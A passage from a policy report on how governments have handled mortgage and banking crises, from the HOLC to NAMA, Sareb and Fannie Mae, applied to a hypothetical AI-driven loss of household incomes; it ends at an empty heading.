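The HOLC's net cash loss was about 1.8% of the money it lent, or $53 a loan. This figure leaves out the value of the federal guarantee, which let the HOLC borrow more cheaply than any private company could have to buy the same loans. If investors had demanded one percentage point more in interest, the agency would have paid about $300 million more and lost $353 million, or 12% of its lending. At two points more, it would have lost 22%. Fishback and colleagues treat this range as the subsidy to housing, because taxpayers bore a risk that private investors would have charged for.

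The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) would very likely have been insolvent in the late 1930s if it had valued its assets at market prices. It survived because nobody forced it to sell them. Fishback and colleagues also credit the war boom, which raised incomes and house prices. Harriss was less sure that the boom helped much, because about 90% of the foreclosures came before the summer of 1940. If prices on later sales were a fifth higher than before the war, the increase brought in only $75 million. The boom also led good borrowers to repay early, which reduced the agency's interest income.

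Harriss's $75 million is still more than the whole $53 million loss. The loans that did not fail posed a larger danger. If the recovery had never come and half the loans extended after 1939 had ended in foreclosure, they would have added about $212 million in losses, at the average of about $1,700 a home, and raised the total loss to nearly 9% of lending. A continuing shock would expose a public lender to a similar second wave of foreclosures.

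Results also varied widely by region. By its own accounts, the HOLC lost 11.8% of the amount it lent in New York and made 9.5% in Illinois. By early 1943, savings and loan groups were pressing it to sell them its mortgages, which were then earning about $1 million a month. A trade magazine argued that government should absorb losses in hard times and hand the business back once it was profitable. Congress declined to force a quick sale, so income from the good loans helped cover losses on the bad ones.

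### The maps

Many people now know the HOLC mainly for its colour-coded maps, which graded city neighbourhoods by lending risk and gave the lowest grade, marked in red, to nearly all Black areas. The agency drew them in the late 1930s, after it had made most of its loans. Governing reports that a study of every HOLC loan in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro found no evidence of discrimination against Black owners, and found that the agency had refinanced many homes in areas it later marked red. The Federal Housing Administration, by contrast, did not insure mortgages in the neighbourhoods where Black homeowners lived.

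Researchers disagree about the harm the maps did. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues estimate in *The HOLC Maps* that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4% to 20% of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-rated zones. They attribute most of the pattern to the poor economic conditions in which Black families already lived. But in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder compare neighbourhoods on either side of the zone boundaries and find that the maps lowered home ownership and house values and increased segregation in later decades. The maps could have mostly recorded existing disadvantage and still made it worse.

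### What would differ today

Fishback and colleagues calculated in 2013 that a modern programme with the same market share would cover 7.6 million loans worth about $2 trillion. A loss of 1.8% on that sum would be $36 billion, and a subsidy of 12% to 22% would be $240 billion to $440 billion. The permanent shock would affect a smaller $1.34 trillion of mortgages, and only some of those borrowers would need a new loan.

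Buying the loans would be harder today, because a loan in the 1930s usually had one owner who could decide to sell it, whereas most American mortgages are now held in securities with many investors. Fishback and colleagues suggest that a government could buy only the right to service the loans. The government could then put staff who are patient with borrowers in charge without buying the debt, though they would still have to follow the investors' rules on changing loans.

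The benefit to lenders would also be smaller, because the government already bears much of the risk. If a new HOLC bought a loan that Fannie Mae guarantees, the expected loss would move from one federally controlled body to another. Lenders would gain mainly on the large loans that banks keep and on private mortgage securities. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would continue to buy new mortgages, so home buyers could probably still get credit. It would therefore matter less that the HOLC could lend when no one else would.

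The reference household would gain little from the HOLC's terms, because its mortgage is already longer than anything the agency offered.

| Terms on the $400,000 debt | Monthly payment | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Present loan, 30 years at 6% | $2,398 | 64% |
| HOLC, interest only at 5% | $1,667 | 44% |
| HOLC, 15 years at 5% | $3,163 | 84% |
| HOLC after 1939, 25 years at 4.5% | $2,223 | 59% |

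The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) might have rejected a household that lost its income to automation, because it turned down people whose income looked too unstable. Its interest-only period suited families who expected to find work again by 1936, though many were still out of work then.

Generous appraisals would also be riskier. Suppose the house is now worth $350,000 because the city's best-paid jobs have gone. An appraiser who still treated $500,000 as normal could pay the lender the full $400,000. If the family then defaulted and foreclosure returned $262,500, taxpayers would lose $137,500. An appraisal at the market price would limit the offer to $280,000 and the loss to $17,500. The lender should accept that offer if it expects to foreclose, because it would get $17,500 more, but it would refuse if it thought the family might keep paying.

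Cheap federal borrowing would still help. At a 6% discount rate, cutting the payment to an affordable $1,162 a month would leave the lender about $51,000 worse off than foreclosing on the $350,000 house. If the government bought the loan for $262,500 with money borrowed at 4.5%, the same payments would be worth about $259,000, so the government would almost break even. But that assumes the family makes every payment for 40 years. The guarantee would replace most of the $51,000 subsidy with a risk that doesn't appear in the budget until borrowers default, as nearly one in five HOLC borrowers did.

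## What do asset purchase corporations achieve, and for whom?

The HOLC bought mortgages so that it could offer homeowners easier terms. Since the late 1980s, asset purchase corporations have mostly taken bad loans off banks so that the banks can lend again, then tried to collect as much as they can. Banks have usually benefited, especially when the government also gave them new capital. Taxpayers gained in Ireland but face a heavy loss in Spain. Borrowers have seldom gained much. *Public asset management companies*, the World Bank's guide for governments by Cerruti Hailey and Neyens, describes the purpose as managing distressed assets and recouping the public cost of a crisis. If such a corporation bought the reference household's loan, and the salary was not coming back, it would probably foreclose.

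### From the bank's books to the buyer

A typical scheme starts with a law that sets out which loans banks may or must hand over. In a 2024 guide for the International Monetary Fund, *The Case for (and Against) Asset Management Companies in Banking Crises*, Otero-Fernández, Ponce and colleagues reviewed 30 such schemes. They found that large property loans suit these schemes best, especially when several banks have lent to the same developer, because a single owner can then negotiate on behalf of all the banks. They advise making banks hand over whole categories of loan, since otherwise a bank will keep the promising ones and sell the rest.

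The corporation then values the loans and buys them, usually with government-guaranteed bonds that it issues. The bank swaps a loan that is hard to sell for a bond that it can borrow against at the central bank. The corporation collects what it can by renegotiating with borrowers, seizing and selling property, finishing half-built developments or selling the loans to investors. It uses the money to pay off its bonds.

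Otero-Fernández and colleagues suggest that purchases should stop after six to twelve months, so that banks can't lend carelessly and expect to sell the bad loans to the corporation. They also want a fixed closing date, because staff who will lose their jobs when the work ends have little reason to finish it quickly.

### What price should the state pay?

Suppose a bank has $500 million of assets and $50 million of capital. One of its assets is a $100 million loan to a property developer who has stopped paying. Investors would pay $40 million for the loan today, but a patient owner could expect to recover money worth $60 million. The bank still records the loan at $100 million.

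| Price the state pays | Bank's loss on the sale | Bank's capital afterwards | State's result if it recovers the $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | None | $50 million | Loses $40 million |
| $60 million | $40 million | $10 million | Breaks even |
| $40 million | $60 million | −$10 million | Gains $20 million |

The bank made the same bad loan in every row, so the price determines only who bears the loss and how visible it is. At $100 million, the bank reports no loss, and taxpayers have given it $40 million that isn't labeled a bailout. At $40 million, the bank is insolvent. It needs $10 million just to cover its debts, and much more before it can lend safely. Even at $60 million, its remaining capital is only about 2% of its assets, so it still needs more. Raising the price from $40 million to $50 million protects the bank's creditors or the deposit insurer from a loss, and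 any increase above $50 million benefits the shareholders.

Otero-Fernández and colleagues recommend paying an asset's long-run value, but that value is hard to know. Suppose the developer's building will bring in $80 million in five years. At a discount rate of 6% a year, it is worth about $60 million today, but an investor who wants a 15% annual return would pay only about $40 million. The $20 million gap is the discount private buyers demand for taking a risk and tying up cash in a crisis.

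Sometimes the charge reflects panic. When many banks have to sell at once and few buyers have cash, prices fall below what the buildings will eventually earn, causing losses at other banks. A public buyer can stop this and make money by waiting. But if investors were right to doubt that the building would ever fetch $80 million, taxpayers have taken on the risk for nothing.

Ireland's National Asset Management Agency (NAMA) paid €31.8 billion for bank loans on which borrowers owed €74 billion, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2025* (2026). The loans' market value was €26.2 billion, and the €5.6 billion that NAMA paid above it was state aid to the five participating banks. The banks still received €42 billion less than their borrowers owed, an overall discount of 57%. The discount ranged from 43% on Bank of Ireland's loans to 61% on Anglo Irish Bank's.

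A bank that can survive without selling will rarely accept such a discount, and will instead keep its loans in the hope that they recover. Public buyers therefore buy mostly from banks that have failed or need public money. More than half of the 30 schemes paid full book value, often because the state had taken over entire failed banks along with their loans.

A government can instead leave the loans at the bank and guarantee part of any losses. This is quicker to arrange and needs no new agency, but taxpayers bear the guaranteed losses while the bank's shareholders keep any gains if the loans recover.

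### Five corporations and how they ended

The next table compares five of the best-known cases. The amounts collected per 100 paid ignore interest and running costs, so a corporation can collect slightly more than 100 and still lose money.

| Corporation | Book value of assets taken | Paid per 100 of book value | Collected per 100 paid | Lifespan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution Trust Corporation, United States | $465 billion (8.2% of GDP) | 100 | 85 | 1989–1995 | Significant loss to taxpayers |
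| Securum and Retriva, Sweden | SEK 112 billion (6.3%) | 59 | 86 | 1993–1997 | Repaid its debts; the state lost SEK 10 billion of capital |
| KAMCO, South Korea | KRW 106 trillion (18.0%) | 36 | 120 | 1997–2012 | Collected more than it paid; the government took over part of its debt |
| NAMA, Ireland | €74 billion (44.2%) | 43 | 153 | From 2009; closing | €5.6 billion surplus |
| Sareb, Spain | €107 billion (10.5%) | 47 | 64 by 2022 | From 2012; due to close in 2027 | Over €20 billion of debt unpaid |

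The United States created the Resolution Trust Corporation to close 747 failed savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans. It took over everything they owned, including loans that borrowers were still repaying, so its 85% recovery rate is a poor measure of how well it handled bad loans. Paying full book value did not reward the associations' owners, because the associations had already failed and the money protected their depositors. The corporation was still expensive, and $60 billion of its $91 billion in funding came directly from the budget. It closed on schedule and passed its last $7.7 billion of assets to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

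Securum has the best reputation of the five, though Swedish taxpayers lost money on it. Together with its smaller sister company Retriva, it took over large company and property loans from two banks, Nordbanken and Götabanken. The state had allowed 10 to 15 years for the work, but Securum finished in about four. It repaid all its debts but returned only SEK 17.8 billion of the SEK 27.8 billion of capital the government had put in. The SEK 10 billion loss was 9% of the loans' book value, which looks modest for a banking crisis.

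The Korea Asset Management Corporation (KAMCO) bought debt at low prices and had few people to pursue, since 1% of its borrowers owed 90% of the money. Nearly a third of what it bought was bonds of one industrial group, Daewoo. KAMCO collected KRW 46 trillion, 20% more than it had paid. At a 6% interest rate, that margin would cover about three years of borrowing, so whether KAMCO made a profit after interest depends on how early in its 15 years the money came in.

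NAMA repaid its last government-guaranteed bonds in October 2017, three years early, and had collected €48.5 billion by the end of 2025. It reports a benefit to the state of €11.2 billion, which combines its €5.6 billion surplus with €5.6 billion of recovered state aid. The state had paid out that aid, so its gain is only the surplus. The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Progress on achievement of NAMA objectives as at end 2024* gives the surplus as €5.15 billion because it excludes about €450 million of corporation tax.

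Neither figure includes a charge for the risk that taxpayers took. A fee of 2% a year on the full €30.2 billion of guaranteed bonds would have cost €4.2 billion over seven years, leaving a small surplus. But NAMA issued those bonds when Ireland was shut out of the bond markets, and private investors would presumably have demanded a higher fee. In 2026 the Irish government introduced a bill to dissolve the agency, whose remaining work is mostly lawsuits and bankruptcy claims.

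Sareb is heading for the opposite result. It paid €50.8 billion for the property loans and repossessed buildings of eight rescued Spanish lenders, seven of them savings banks. Private financial institutions initially held 55% of its shares. Otero-Fernández and colleagues note that governments usually take minority stakes to keep the debt out of the public accounts, although the state had guaranteed Sareb's bonds. A 2015 change in its accounting rules made Sareb value its assets at market prices and report heavy losses, and in 2022 the state took majority control.

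According to Qué!'s *La vivienda pública de Casa 47 arranca con 20.000 millones de deuda* (2026), Sareb will leave €20.6 billion of debt unpaid when it is liquidated in 2027. The bill could be higher, since Sareb (2025) announced in July 2025 that it had repaid just over 44% of its original debt, which would leave about €28 billion. In 2024 it earned record revenue of €3.06 billion but repaid only €1.23 billion of debt, presumably because interest, upkeep and running costs took much of the rest. Sareb's *Informe semestral 2025* (2025) confirms that the national budget will pay the state-guaranteed debt that remains when the company closes.

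### Why some did better

NAMA and Sareb bought similar kinds of assets at similar discounts, about three years apart, yet NAMA collected more than twice as much for each euro it spent. Management may explain some of the difference, but the assets and the markets mattered a great deal. NAMA had about 800 groups of borrowers, each group owing €92 million on average, and over a third of its property by value was in Britain. London provided 26% of its sales. Sareb had thousands of small assets in Spain, including loans as small as €250,000 and repossessed properties worth €100,000. Much of the property was land or unfinished buildings, which earn nothing and still need upkeep.

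It is hard to tell how much of a scheme's result came from luck with the property market and how much from skill in pricing. Of the schemes for which Otero-Fernández and colleagues had enough information, only half repaid all their initial funding, and only five collected more than half of the loans' book value. Nearly two-thirds had a closing date, but only a handful closed by then. More than 40% were still running at the end of 2022, which suggests that their founders expected to sell much faster than they could.

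Klingebiel (2000), in *The use of asset management companies in the resolution of banking crises*, studied seven earlier agencies. Three aimed to restructure companies' debts, and only the Swedish one managed its portfolio well. Four aimed to sell assets quickly, and two succeeded. The two that succeeded had property that buyers wanted, professional managers whom politicians left alone, enough funding and workable foreclosure laws. The two that failed, in Mexico and the Philippines, were "doomed from the start" because governments had given them fraudulent assets or loans that banks had made for political reasons, which no agency could collect on without confronting the people who had arranged them.

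*Bad bank resolutions and bank lending* (Brei, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020), a study of 135 banks in 15 European banking systems from 2000 to 2016, found that moving bad loans into a separate company revived lending only when the bank also received new capital. New capital alone did not revive lending either. This fits the pricing example, in which a bank that sells its bad loans at a fair price has almost no capital left. Separation also worked better when private investors funded it, when the bank moved a smaller share of its assets, and in countries with more efficient legal systems.

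A later paper by the same researchers, *How effective are bad bank resolutions?*, is more favourable to asset purchases. It covers 18 countries up to 2019 and compares changes in lending at treated banks with changes at other banks. Banks that moved bad loans off their books gradually increased their lending. Banks that received state capital mostly used it to absorb losses on problem loans, and cut their lending. However, governments chose which banks got which treatment, so the recapitalised banks may have been in worse shape to begin with.

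More lending would help an economy recover from an automation shock, but no bank would give the reference household a new loan on an income of $45,000 a year.

### What borrowers got

NAMA's legal duty was to get the best achievable financial return for the state and to deal with its assets quickly. Its borrowers were developers and investors, so it did not aim to help them. The public gained some housing. NAMA funded about 14,660 new homes, delivered about 3,000 homes for social housing, and by its own count helped bring about nearly 45,000 homes in some way. These homes were for new occupants and did not ease anyone's existing mortgage.

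When the Spanish state took control of Sareb in 2022, it added "sustainability and social utility" to the company's purpose. According to *Respuesta del Gobierno*, a written reply to parliament in June 2026, Sareb now transfers homes, building land and unfinished projects that meet the government's criteria to Casa 47, the new state housing company, and sells the rest to repay debt. Vulnerable people living in homes bound for Casa 47 can get a social rent. Sareb approved more than 9,000 social lettings in 2024, and about 40,000 homes are due to pass to Casa 47. Sareb says its Help to Work programme helped more than 600 people into jobs in 2025.

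Aranda Millán (2026), however, reported in *El limbo de los inquilinos de Sareb en Fuenlabrada* on tenants near Madrid who had waited years for an answer and said they only wanted to pay rent. A court had already tried to remove them with a 2025 ruling. Sareb said it would offer them affordable rents. Sareb's new purpose also reduces its income, because homes that go to Casa 47 do not bring in money from buyers. In its half-year report, Sareb accepts that it will repay less debt as a result, and taxpayers will cover the difference through the guarantee.

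### Why home loans are harder to manage

NAMA's €74 billion in loans was owed by 800 groups of borrowers. The same sum in €400,000 mortgages would be owed by 185,000 households. Nearly 800 people worked at NAMA at some point in its 16 years. At its peak, the HOLC had one employee for about every 50 loans it made, and at that ratio 185,000 mortgages would need 3,700 staff. Software would reduce that number today, but someone would still have to establish what each family earns and can afford.

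Otero-Fernández and colleagues advise leaving small retail loans with the banks that made them. A developer's loan can be repaid by selling the building, whoever the developer is, but a household's loan is worth most if the household keeps paying, and the original lender usually knows more about how likely that is. Buying home loans also doesn't bring competing creditors together, because most families have only one main mortgage lender. Borrowers may pay less reliably if they think a public agency won't dare to evict them.

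UK Asset Resolution did well with a loan portfolio that was 95% residential. It acquired £116 billion of assets from Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley, two banks that the British government had nationalised. By May 2019 it had repaid the £48.7 billion that it owed the government, and it reported a total profit of about £8 billion. But it had taken on all of the two banks' loans, good and bad, and most British borrowers kept their incomes. The Mongolian Asset Recovery Agency had a far worse portfolio, in which about 70% of the loans were to individuals, and recovered only 14% of their value. Mongolia's banks and courts in the late 1990s were very different from Britain's, so the high share of loans to individuals can't fully explain the low recovery.

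The British case suggests that, in an AI shock, a government could hold millions of ordinary mortgages without losing money if most of the borrowers kept paying. It gives much less reason to expect that result if all the borrowers had lost their salaries.

### What would change if the job were to protect households?

Suppose the reference household has permanently lost its salary and its house is worth $350,000. A corporation that bought the loan for $262,500, the amount that foreclosure would return, would break even by foreclosing. It would lose about $51,000 by accepting affordable payments, which are worth only $211,000. If its job is to recover money, its managers would have to foreclose.

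Parliament could tell the corporation to modify loans anyway, but someone would still have to pay the $51,000. If the corporation paid the bank only $211,000, the bank would bear the cost. A solvent bank would refuse because it could get more by foreclosing, so this works only with failed banks or compulsory sales. Otherwise taxpayers pay, either openly through a subsidy or years later, when the corporation closes with unpaid debts. Otero-Fernández and colleagues strongly prefer the open subsidy, because a corporation with several goals can blame any loss on its social duties and finds it harder to resist lobbying. Sareb will be hard to judge for this reason, since its debts were already too large before 2022 and its social purpose now adds to them.

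An asset purchase corporation with a household mandate could apply the same terms to every borrower, a clear advantage over leaving the loans with many lenders. It could also let borrowers sell their homes for less than they owe, rent homes back to their former owners, or hold empty houses off the market in a city where too many are for sale. A strict closing date would make it difficult to rent out homes or hold them off the market.

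### Pricing loans when nobody knows if the jobs will return

The price of a home loan in an AI shock would depend largely on forecasts of employment. If the reference household's salary returns, its loan is worth the full $400,000 instead of $262,500, so a buyer who thinks the chances are even would pay about $331,000. If the state pays that price and the jobs never come back, it loses about $69,000 on each such loan, which amounts to a subsidy to the bank.

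Otero-Fernández and colleagues recommend waiting to buy until the first panic is over, when values are easier to judge. A government could also make the price depend on how the loans later perform, as Mexico did in the 1990s when it left banks with 20% to 30% of any loss on the loans it bought. But the bank then keeps some of the risk, so its investors will still worry.

In the continuing shock, a public buyer could also lose money by waiting, because house prices may keep falling. The usual argument for a public buyer is that crisis prices are too low and will recover, and NAMA and UK Asset Resolution both gained from waiting. Suppose instead that a $350,000 house loses another 5% of its value each year. After five years it is worth $271,000, and foreclosure brings in $203,000, or about $151,000 in today's money. If the family pays $1,162 a month in the meantime, that adds about $60,000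 in today's money, for a total of $211,000. The corporation would have received some $52,000 more by foreclosing at the start.

A corporation in that position has a reason to sell quickly, and if it holds thousands of homes in one city, its own sales will push prices down faster. It could protect taxpayers by paying banks a price that assumes further falls. The bank would then get $211,000 instead of $262,500 for this household's loan, and its capital would shrink by about $52,000 more on the day of the sale.

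## When does a government need to take over the lenders?

A government needs to take over a lender when losses have used up its capital, no private investor will replace it, and closing the lender would cut off deposits or credit that many people depend on. A lender that is only short of cash can stay in private hands if the central bank lends to it or the state guarantees its debts. Sweden, Ireland and Britain have all used temporary nationalisation since 1990, owning or controlling failing lenders until they could sell or close them. Swedish taxpayers lost about half of what they put in, and Irish taxpayers lost everything they put into Anglo Irish Bank. In 2008 the United States gave its banks capital but left them under private control. It also took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which it still controls.

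### From guarantee to sale

A rescue usually starts with a guarantee, because creditors can withdraw their money within days while examining a bank's loans takes months. Officials then estimate the losses and decide which banks can recover. Shareholders lose first, as the state cancels their shares or issues so many new ones that the old ones represent only a small part of the bank. The state then adds capital, and later sells or closes the bank.

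Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, funded by $80 billion of deposits, $12 billion of bonds and $8 billion of shareholders' capital. If examiners find losses of $5 billion, $3 billion of capital remains. The state could buy $5 billion of new shares at a fair price, which would give it five-eighths of the bank and leave the old shareholders with the rest. If the losses are instead $11 billion, the shareholders' stake is worthless and the bank owes $3 billion more than it owns.

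| Way of dealing with an $11 billion loss | State pays | Who controls the bank | Who bears the $3 billion shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital without control | $11 billion | The old shareholders | Taxpayers, unless later profits cover it |
| Takeover | $11 billion | The state | Taxpayers, unless the bank's value recovers |
| Losses for creditors | Nothing | The bondholders, whose $12 billion of bonds become shares worth $9 billion | The bondholders |

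Taking over a bank costs the state as much at the start as supplying capital without taking control, but the state gets the whole gain if the bank recovers. If the state only supplies capital, it normally gets a fixed dividend and its money back, and shareholders who would have lost everything keep the rest.

Home loans alone would rarely bring a bank to this point. In the earlier example, a bank lost 30% of its capital when a tenth of its borrowers defaulted and house prices fell by 30%. If prices fell by 40%, the bank would lose about 36% of each defaulted loan, and more than a fifth of its borrowers would have to default to use up its capital. The greater danger is that other loans go bad at the same time, as they did in Sweden.

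### Sweden's guarantee

Swedish banks lost most heavily on commercial property. By the last quarter of 1992, their credit losses were running at 7.5% of their lending, about twice their operating profits. Englund (2015) found that empty office space in Stockholm rose sharply in 1990 because office employment was falling, while new building was modest. An AI shock to office work could hurt lenders in the same way.

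At first the Swedish government handled each bank separately. It already owned most of Nordbanken, and in 1992 it bought out the remaining private shareholders for SEK 2 billion. Gota Bank, the country's fourth-largest, lost 5% of its deposits in one week that April, after its main owner signalled that it might not provide more money. In September the government guaranteed all of Gota's debts, and Nordbanken later bought the bank for one krona.

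Two weeks after the Gota guarantee, as foreign lenders pulled back, the government extended it to every bank. New Bagehot Project's *Sweden*, a case study of the scheme, puts the total covered at SEK 1.5 trillion, about a year's GDP. The guarantee protected all creditors except shareholders and holders of perpetual subordinated loans, which rank just above shares. The main opposition party agreed in advance, so markets believed the promise months before parliament voted on it.

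A new Bank Support Authority then examined the banks that wanted help. It hired outside consultants to review their loans and supported only banks that it expected to be profitable in the long run. A 1993 law let the state force shareholders to sell it their shares if their bank's capital had fallen below 2% of its assets. Parliament set no spending limit, because Finland had set one and then had to raise it, which did considerable political damage.

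Most banks needed little more than the guarantee, which never paid out. SEB, which had suffered heavy losses, raised new capital from its owners. The state promised to buy shares in another bank, Föreningsbanken, if its capital ratio fell below 9%, but it never had to.

The government paid out SEK 66 billion, of which only SEK 3.1 billion went to former private owners. Most of the rest was capital for Nordbanken, Gota and Securum, the company that took over Nordbanken's bad loans. Englund cites an estimate that the net cost was SEK 35 billion, or 2.1% of GDP, when Securum closed in 1997. A later calculation that followed the state's shares until 2013 gave a figure of 1.5% of 1991 GDP. By then Nordbanken had become part of Nordea, the region's largest bank. The state sold its last 7% of Nordea in September 2013, about 21 years after the guarantee, for SEK 21.6 billion (Euro Weekly News, 2013).

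Much of the recovery was due to the fall in the krona, which lost about a fifth of its value after the government stopped defending its exchange rate. Exports boomed, and every large bank was profitable again by 1995. Even so, government debt rose from around 40% of GDP to 75%, mainly because the recession cut tax receipts and raised welfare spending. In the continuing shock, wage taxes would shrink too, and a cheaper currency would not necessarily bring back work that software now does.

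### Ireland's guarantee

Ireland's banks also suffered runs, in September 2008. The authorities raised the limit on insured deposits from €20,000 to €100,000, and then guaranteed nearly all of the main banks' debts when the runs continued (Schaefer-Brown 2022, *Ireland*). The Journal puts the guaranteed debts at about €440 billion, ten times the national debt.

Anglo Irish Bank, which specialised in property lending and had €101.3 billion of assets (Gupta, Khairallah and Nik Moktar, 2025), was deeply insolvent, although Irish officials had at first thought the banks were only short of cash. The state nationalised Anglo Irish in January 2009. By the end of 2010 the government had put €46.8 billion into the banking system, and a central bank review in 2011 found that three of the surviving banks needed more capital. The total eventually reached €66.8 billion.

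Sweden had also issued its guarantee before it knew the size of the losses, but it examined the banks' books within months and most of them proved solvent. A guarantee costs little if the banks can recover, but if they can't, the state must pay creditors who would otherwise have shared the loss. Claims under the Irish guarantees came to only €1.1 billion because the state kept adding capital to stop the banks from defaulting.

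In 2011 the state merged Anglo with Irish Nationwide, a smaller failed lender, and two years later it put the combined company into liquidation. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Net cost of banking stabilisation measures* puts the net cost of these two lenders at €37.3 billion by the end of 2021. That is more than the €34.7 billion the state invested in them, because it had to pay interest on the money it borrowed. All the bank rescues together had cost a net €45.7 billion, and interest was adding at least €0.7 billion a year.

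Ireland's rescue of its three surviving banks looks much better. In *Will PTSB sale leave taxpayers in profit after bailing out the banks?*, McAleer (2026) calculates that the state will get back €30.7 billion on the €29.3 billion it put into them, a small profit. The Journal objects that the government's similar figures leave out the cost of borrowing. For these banks, that cost had reached €8.5 billion by the end of 2021, and including it would turn the profit into a loss of roughly €7 billion.

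The state still owned 57.5% of one of them, PTSB, in December 2026. It had agreed to sell to the Austrian group Bawag, but the High Court refused to approve the takeover because minority shareholders had not voted on it separately (The Irish Times' *State’s ‘irrevocable’ support for Bawag bid for PTSB ‘would lapse’* (2026)).

### Northern Rock and RBS

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, relied on borrowing from financial markets, and when that funding dried up in 2007 it asked the Bank of England for help. News of the request set off what the Irish parliament's banking inquiry calls the first run on a British bank in more than a century (Oireachtas). The government looked for a private buyer, rejected the offers and nationalised the bank in February 2008. An independent valuer later decided the shares had been worth nothing.

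The UK government split Northern Rock in 2010. It put £1.4 billion of capital into a new bank that held the deposits and some of the best mortgages. Virgin Money bought that bank two years later for about £750 million up front. The older mortgages went to UK Asset Resolution, which eventually made a profit.

The UK government diluted the shareholders of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), then one of the largest banks in the world, without removing them. It put in £45.5 billion during 2008 and 2009, and its stake peaked at 84.4%. The shares kept trading, and a separate state company managed the government's stake. According to the UK government's *Government completes exit from NatWest*, the Treasury sold its last shares in the bank, since renamed NatWest, on May 30, 2025. By then it had recovered £35 billion, including £24.8 billion from selling shares and £4.9 billion in dividends.

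The £10.5 billion shortfall doesn't include nearly 17 years of interest on the original £45.5 billion. Ministers are very likely right that a collapse would have cost far more, but that leaves largely open whether they could have sold sooner or imposed larger losses on RBS's investors. The rescue of Lloyds, which received £20.3 billion, was shorter and went better. The government sold its last shares in 2017 at a gain of £900 million before interest, according to FStech's *UK government completes exit from NatWest after 17-year bailout* (2025).

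### Capital without control

In October 2008 the US Treasury put $125 billion into nine large banks at once, including some that said they didn't need it, so that accepting the money would not mark a bank as weak. It eventually invested about $205 billion in 707 banks under this Capital Purchase Program. The preferred shares it bought paid a 5% dividend, rising to 9% after five years, and gave the government no vote on ordinary business. It also received warrants to buy ordinary shares later at a fixed price. The Treasury limited executive pay and dividends at the banks but set no targets for new lending or mortgage relief.

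American officials gave the largest banks money before examining them. In spring 2009 they tested 19 of these banks against a deeper recession and told ten to raise another $75 billion in total. Most of it came from private investors, who trusted the published results. Citigroup came closest to nationalisation. The government owned about a third of its ordinary shares by September 2009 and sold the last of them in December 2010. The government also closed more than 400 smaller banks, usually by selling their deposits and branches to a healthier bank over a weekend.

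The Treasury got back about $227 billion from the Capital Purchase Program, and most of the largest banks repaid within about two years. This doesn't prove that leaving the banks in private control was better than taking them over, because the Federal Reserve was also lending heavily to the same banks, the government was guaranteeing their new bonds, and the economy recovered. If the economy hadn't recovered, shareholders would have kept control of banks that survived on public money.

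| Rescue | State put in | Result | End of the state's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish banks | SEK 66 billion | Net cost of SEK 35 billion, after interest | 2013 |
| Anglo Irish Bank and Irish Nationwide | €34.7 billion | Net cost of €37.3 billion, after interest | Liquidated from 2013 |
| Ireland's three surviving banks | €29.3 billion | €30.7 billion expected back, before interest | PTSB unsold in December 2026 |
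| RBS | £45.5 billion | £35 billion back, before interest | 2025 |
| Lloyds | £20.3 billion | £21.2 billion back, before interest | 2017 |
| US Capital Purchase Program | $205 billion | $227 billion back, before interest | Large banks mostly by 2010 |

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The US government would bear much of the loss from a prime mortgage crisis without any new takeover. At the end of 2024 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed $6.6 trillion of mortgage securities, about half of all American mortgage debt, according to the Real Estate Roundtable, a property-industry lobby. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, runs both companies under a conservatorship, in which private shareholders keep their shares but have no control.

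The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion to cover any gap between what it owned and what it owed. It later doubled the limit and then effectively removed it for three years. In return, Georgetown's Steers Center explains, the Treasury received senior preferred shares that paid 10% a year, and warrants to buy 79.9% of each company's ordinary shares. The warrants expire on September 7, 2028 (U.S. Treasury, 2026).

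The companies drew $191.5 billion in all, so the dividend came to about $19 billion a year, and at times they borrowed more from the Treasury to pay it. In 2012 the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with a claim on nearly all of their profits, and from 2013 each company could keep only a small reserve, initially $3 billion. According to PolicyRisk's *Fannie Mae & Freddie Mac in Conservatorship*, they have paid more than $300 billion.

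Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have paid the Treasury over $100 billion more than they drew, but the payments were dividends and did not reduce what the companies owe. Since 2019 the Treasury has let them keep their profits in exchange for a larger claim on them. That claim had reached $400 billion by early 2026, and in a liquidation the Treasury would collect all of it before ordinary shareholders received anything.

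Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a combined net worth of $179 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against a capital requirement of $328 billion. Fannie Mae (2026) reported a net worth of over $116 billion and a profit of $4 billion for the second quarter. At that rate of profit, it would need more than four years to reach its own requirement of $187 billion. Under changes made in January 2025, the companies can leave state control only if they meet the capital requirements and the Treasury consents (NAHB's *FHFA, Treasury Modify Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac Conservatorship Agreements* (2025)).

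Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are unlikely to leave government control soon. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to tackle their ownership in "the next year, the year after" (Mueller 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). One analyst thinks the 2028 election will soon draw attention away from the issue (Finkelstein 2026, *GSEs' futures to remain uncertain, possibly for years*). If an AI shock came in the next few years, the government would probably still control both companies.

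Both companies are less likely to face a sudden shortage of cash than they were in 2008. They used to borrow heavily to hold mortgages as investments, but the New York Fed reports that these holdings had shrunk to about $247 billion by November 2025. They now mostly earn fees for guaranteeing loans. This change does not reduce their losses when borrowers default.

The reference household's loan gives a rough estimate of how many defaults the companies could absorb. If house prices fall by 30%, the loss on each defaulted loan is about 24% of the debt. The companies' combined net worth would run out once about 11% of the loans they guarantee defaulted. The Treasury's remaining commitment of about $254 billion would cover defaults up to about 28%, and after that Congress would have to approve more money. These estimates leave out the companies' yearly profits and the private investors who share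 some of their losses, so the true limits are somewhat higher.

In the permanent shock, only 10% of borrowers lose their income, and most of them would probably keep paying for a while, so the companies' net worth should cover the losses. The continuing shock could exhaust it. The companies also have to record expected losses early, so the Treasury might have to pay before most of the foreclosures happen.

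### Would creditors pay first next time?

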